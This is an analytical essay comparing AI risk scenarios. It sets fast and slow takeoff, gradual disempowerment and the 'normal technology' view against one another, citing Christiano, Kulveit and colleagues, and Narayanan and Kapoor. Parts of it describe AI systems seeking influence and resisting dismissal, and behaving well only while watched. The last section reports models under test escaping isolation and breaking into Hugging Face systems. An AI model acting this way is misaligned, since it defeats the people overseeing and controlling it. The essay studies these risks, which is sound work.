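Whether AI can become dangerous without a singularity makes a large difference to the overall risk. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. If, for illustration, an explosion has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe and slower progress has a 10% chance, the overall risk is 25% for someone who gives an explosion even odds, 16% for someone who gives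 it 20%, and 10% for someone who rules it out. If slower progress is harmless, those figures fall to 20%, 8% and zero. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

Most of these writers have in mind a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), both assume no sudden acceleration but reach opposite conclusions about this catastrophe. Together with older views, they cover all four combinations of whether AI accelerates suddenly and whether the catastrophe follows.

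| Sharp acceleration? | Do people lose control? | Held by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Nobody has time to correct a machine with the wrong goals |
| Yes | No | Hanson | Machines that are part of the economy gain little by destroying it |
| No | Yes | Kulveit and colleagues | Economies and states stop needing people |
| No | No | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly enough for existing institutions to keep control |

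The commentator Prakash Narayanan is blunter than Hanson in defending the view that AI can accelerate without becoming dangerous. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take control of the future. This is a reasonable argument against one AI taking over, but it doesn't show that people would stay in charge, because a market made up mostly of competing AIs could also exclude them.

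### Why speed is dangerous

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor. As long as each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that decades of slow AI research don't show how fast an AI would improve after passing a similar threshold. The physicists had worked out in advance what their reactor would do, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

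Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* adds the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. Whether any project gets one depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts compared with the leader's head start. If the leader is six months ahead, its rivals go through nearly all of a ten-year explosion alongside it, but a one-week explosion is over before the second project starts its own.

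The argument from speed applies to more than rogue machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They might have to decide quickly about new biological weapons, for example, or about automated armies that would let a dictator rule without the loyalty of human soldiers.

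MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and their estimate doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In their cautious scenario, AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop growing, and it never sets off a self-sustaining loop of better software. Each year, companies still double the computing power for running AI and get 2.5 times as much work out of each unit. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that compressing a century into a decade takes roughly a thousandfold increase, which they raise to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, because experiments are slow.

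The extra factor of ten is the weakest part of this estimate. If people still had to do a tenth of research at human speed, these weak links would limit the overall speedup to tenfold, just enough to fit a century of research into a decade. A larger share of slow tasks would make that impossible.

Faster research could also make AI safer, since machines could work on safety too. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen expects capabilities to benefit more, and human oversight to break down as automated work grows. This is plausible because tests can measure gains in capability, but it is hard to check whether a system has hidden goals.

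If speed is dangerous, slower progress should be safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this, although its authors are examining the claim because they think people at OpenAI believe it. Gradual progress lets researchers study weaker systems before stronger ones exist. But it has no obvious stopping point, because people might take many small steps that each looked safe even if they would refuse a single step that clearly risked disaster.

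### Christiano and slow takeoff

Paul Christiano became the best-known defender of a "slow takeoff", but even a takeoff that is slow by his definition offers little reassurance. According to AI Impacts, he defines it as one with a full four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so even in the early part of a slow takeoff it would double almost five times as fast.

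World output could also be a late warning of dangerous AI, because an AI system or its owner could gain control of key companies, weapons or officials before growth changed much.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such a takeoff could go wrong. In the first part of the story, AI gets very good at achieving what people can measure, which is not always what they want. For instance, a police force that uses AI to cut reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence because seeking influence helped them succeed. After a gradual build-up, these systems cause sudden breakdowns.

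He explained in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might not be able to reverse the process. If they had delegated most of the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other workforce to go back to, and the AI workforce as a whole would be powerful enough to prevent anyone from dismissing it.

By November 2026 Christiano was also worried about a fast takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%. He defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. In September his estimates had been 4% for one year and 15% for three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió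 de un riesgo alto* (2026). He calls all such numbers subjective.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that automated AI research is his main worry for the very short term. If AI research does not speed itself up, the high estimate for the next year loses most of its support. The longer-term warning loses less because it depends mainly on continued progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years. Judging by progress since 2018, he thinks there could by then be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

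### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that doesn't require any AI to rebel or even disobey. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think the more important, though less visible, reason is that these systems can't work without human labour. For example, someone can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

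If AI does work more cheaply than people, wages stop being people's main source of money, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Businesses also hand over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to AI, because requiring human approval for everything makes a company slower than its competitors. People may stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes it more necessary to replace those people.

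Governments depend on people too, for taxes, administration and soldiers. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less need to keep its citizens productive or satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human police and soldiers can refuse.

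They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps more so than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that much of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. The risk could remain even if a company tested each of its models thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

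The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Pensioners in many countries also have a lot of political influence even though they don't work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people's labour and that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old. No country has ever stopped needing most of its people, so history can't settle the question.

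Employment figures show little sign of the process so far. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of American output had stayed around 60% for over a century. That share is now at a record low, but the decline began long before today's AI.

### Where Ford's slump could lead instead

Gradual disempowerment can begin the way Martin Ford's technology paradox does, with machines taking over a large share of jobs. Ford thought progress would then stop for lack of customers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect progress to continue because other buyers replace the workers as customers.

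The invented economy used earlier to compare Ford with Hanson shows the difference. Before automation, workers buy 58.5% of what the economy produces. In the outcome where investment rises enough to prevent a slump, production grows by a fifth, but workers buy only 27% of it. Hanson's answer to Ford is right in this case, since the economy grows and the machines get built. But because workers buy a smaller share of production, the economy responds much less to what they want. We should therefore take gradual disempowerment more seriously the better Hanson's answer works.

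According to Kulveit and colleagues, Ford's remedy, an income paid for by taxing automation, moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments depend on the government's goodwill, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Payments alone therefore might not protect people's influence, though I would not treat this as a reason to leave them without an income.

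A halt in AI progress would prevent much of this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The criticism is fair, since machines can't replace most workers unless they become able to do most work. Slowing innovation would therefore protect people from gradual disempowerment only if AI leveled off before that point. If AI took twice as long to get there, people would have more time to prepare but would face the same problem.

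### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, do not think its effects will be small. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they reject treating AI as a new species that will act on its own and may become superintelligent.

Their main argument is that building a capable model is only the first stage. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes invention, such as a language model, from innovation, such as a code editor built around it, and from diffusion, when people adopt the product and change how they work. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital, for example, can't reorganize itself around a new model every few months. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay in one of its courses, summarizes it as concluding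 that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give great power to an untested system. They argue that an AI would have to perform reliably on less important decisions before it made important ones, and that its owners would discover if it pursued a goal in absurd or harmful ways. For the remaining risks, they favour resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence, because these could concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that their argument leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

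*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035. It denies, however, that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but it never competed with people at making decisions.

Their case also depends on people being able to act cautiously. A company that loses customers to a faster rival may hand over decisions to an AI system before testing it properly. Testing is also less useful if a system behaves well only while it is being trained or watched, a possibility that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. Slow adoption in hospitals does little to slow AI research, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as they work.

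Even so, slow diffusion is the best reason to doubt that a powerful model would transform everything at once. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions in many parts of the economy have time to adapt, but they give much weaker reasons to think the institutions will use that time well. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz warns of strong pressure to hand decisions to superintelligent AI, even if the AI does what people want, and argues that avoiding a handover takes more than not planning one.

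### Harm from present systems

AI can already cause harm without a singularity, and hacking is the clearest case. BetaKit reports that Christiano considers current systems adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. Clark describes a race in which some people use AI to build better defences while others use it to break in. Improvements in coding help both sides, so a developer can't easily improve defence without also improving attack.

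This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because defenders get better tools too, which makes resilience a sensible response. But criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate many failed attempts, so AI may spread faster among them than in hospitals. Such attacks are poor evidence about loss of control, because people choose to carry them out.

Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI well short of superintelligence can do serious things its developers tried to prevent. Marcus calls it a drill, since a person started it and OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place. But he warns that a future superintelligence could escape control unless safety work improves radically.

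Christiano and Wiblin see a closer resemblance to a takeover. They say the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the models did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The main dispute is whether more capable models would go further. Mowshowitz suggests that such a system might keep expanding its control to protect what it had gained, or might collect its high score and lose interest. We can't tell from the July incident which is more likely. An incident would show a loss of control in Christiano's sense only if people knew about the AI systems involved, tried to stop them and could not.
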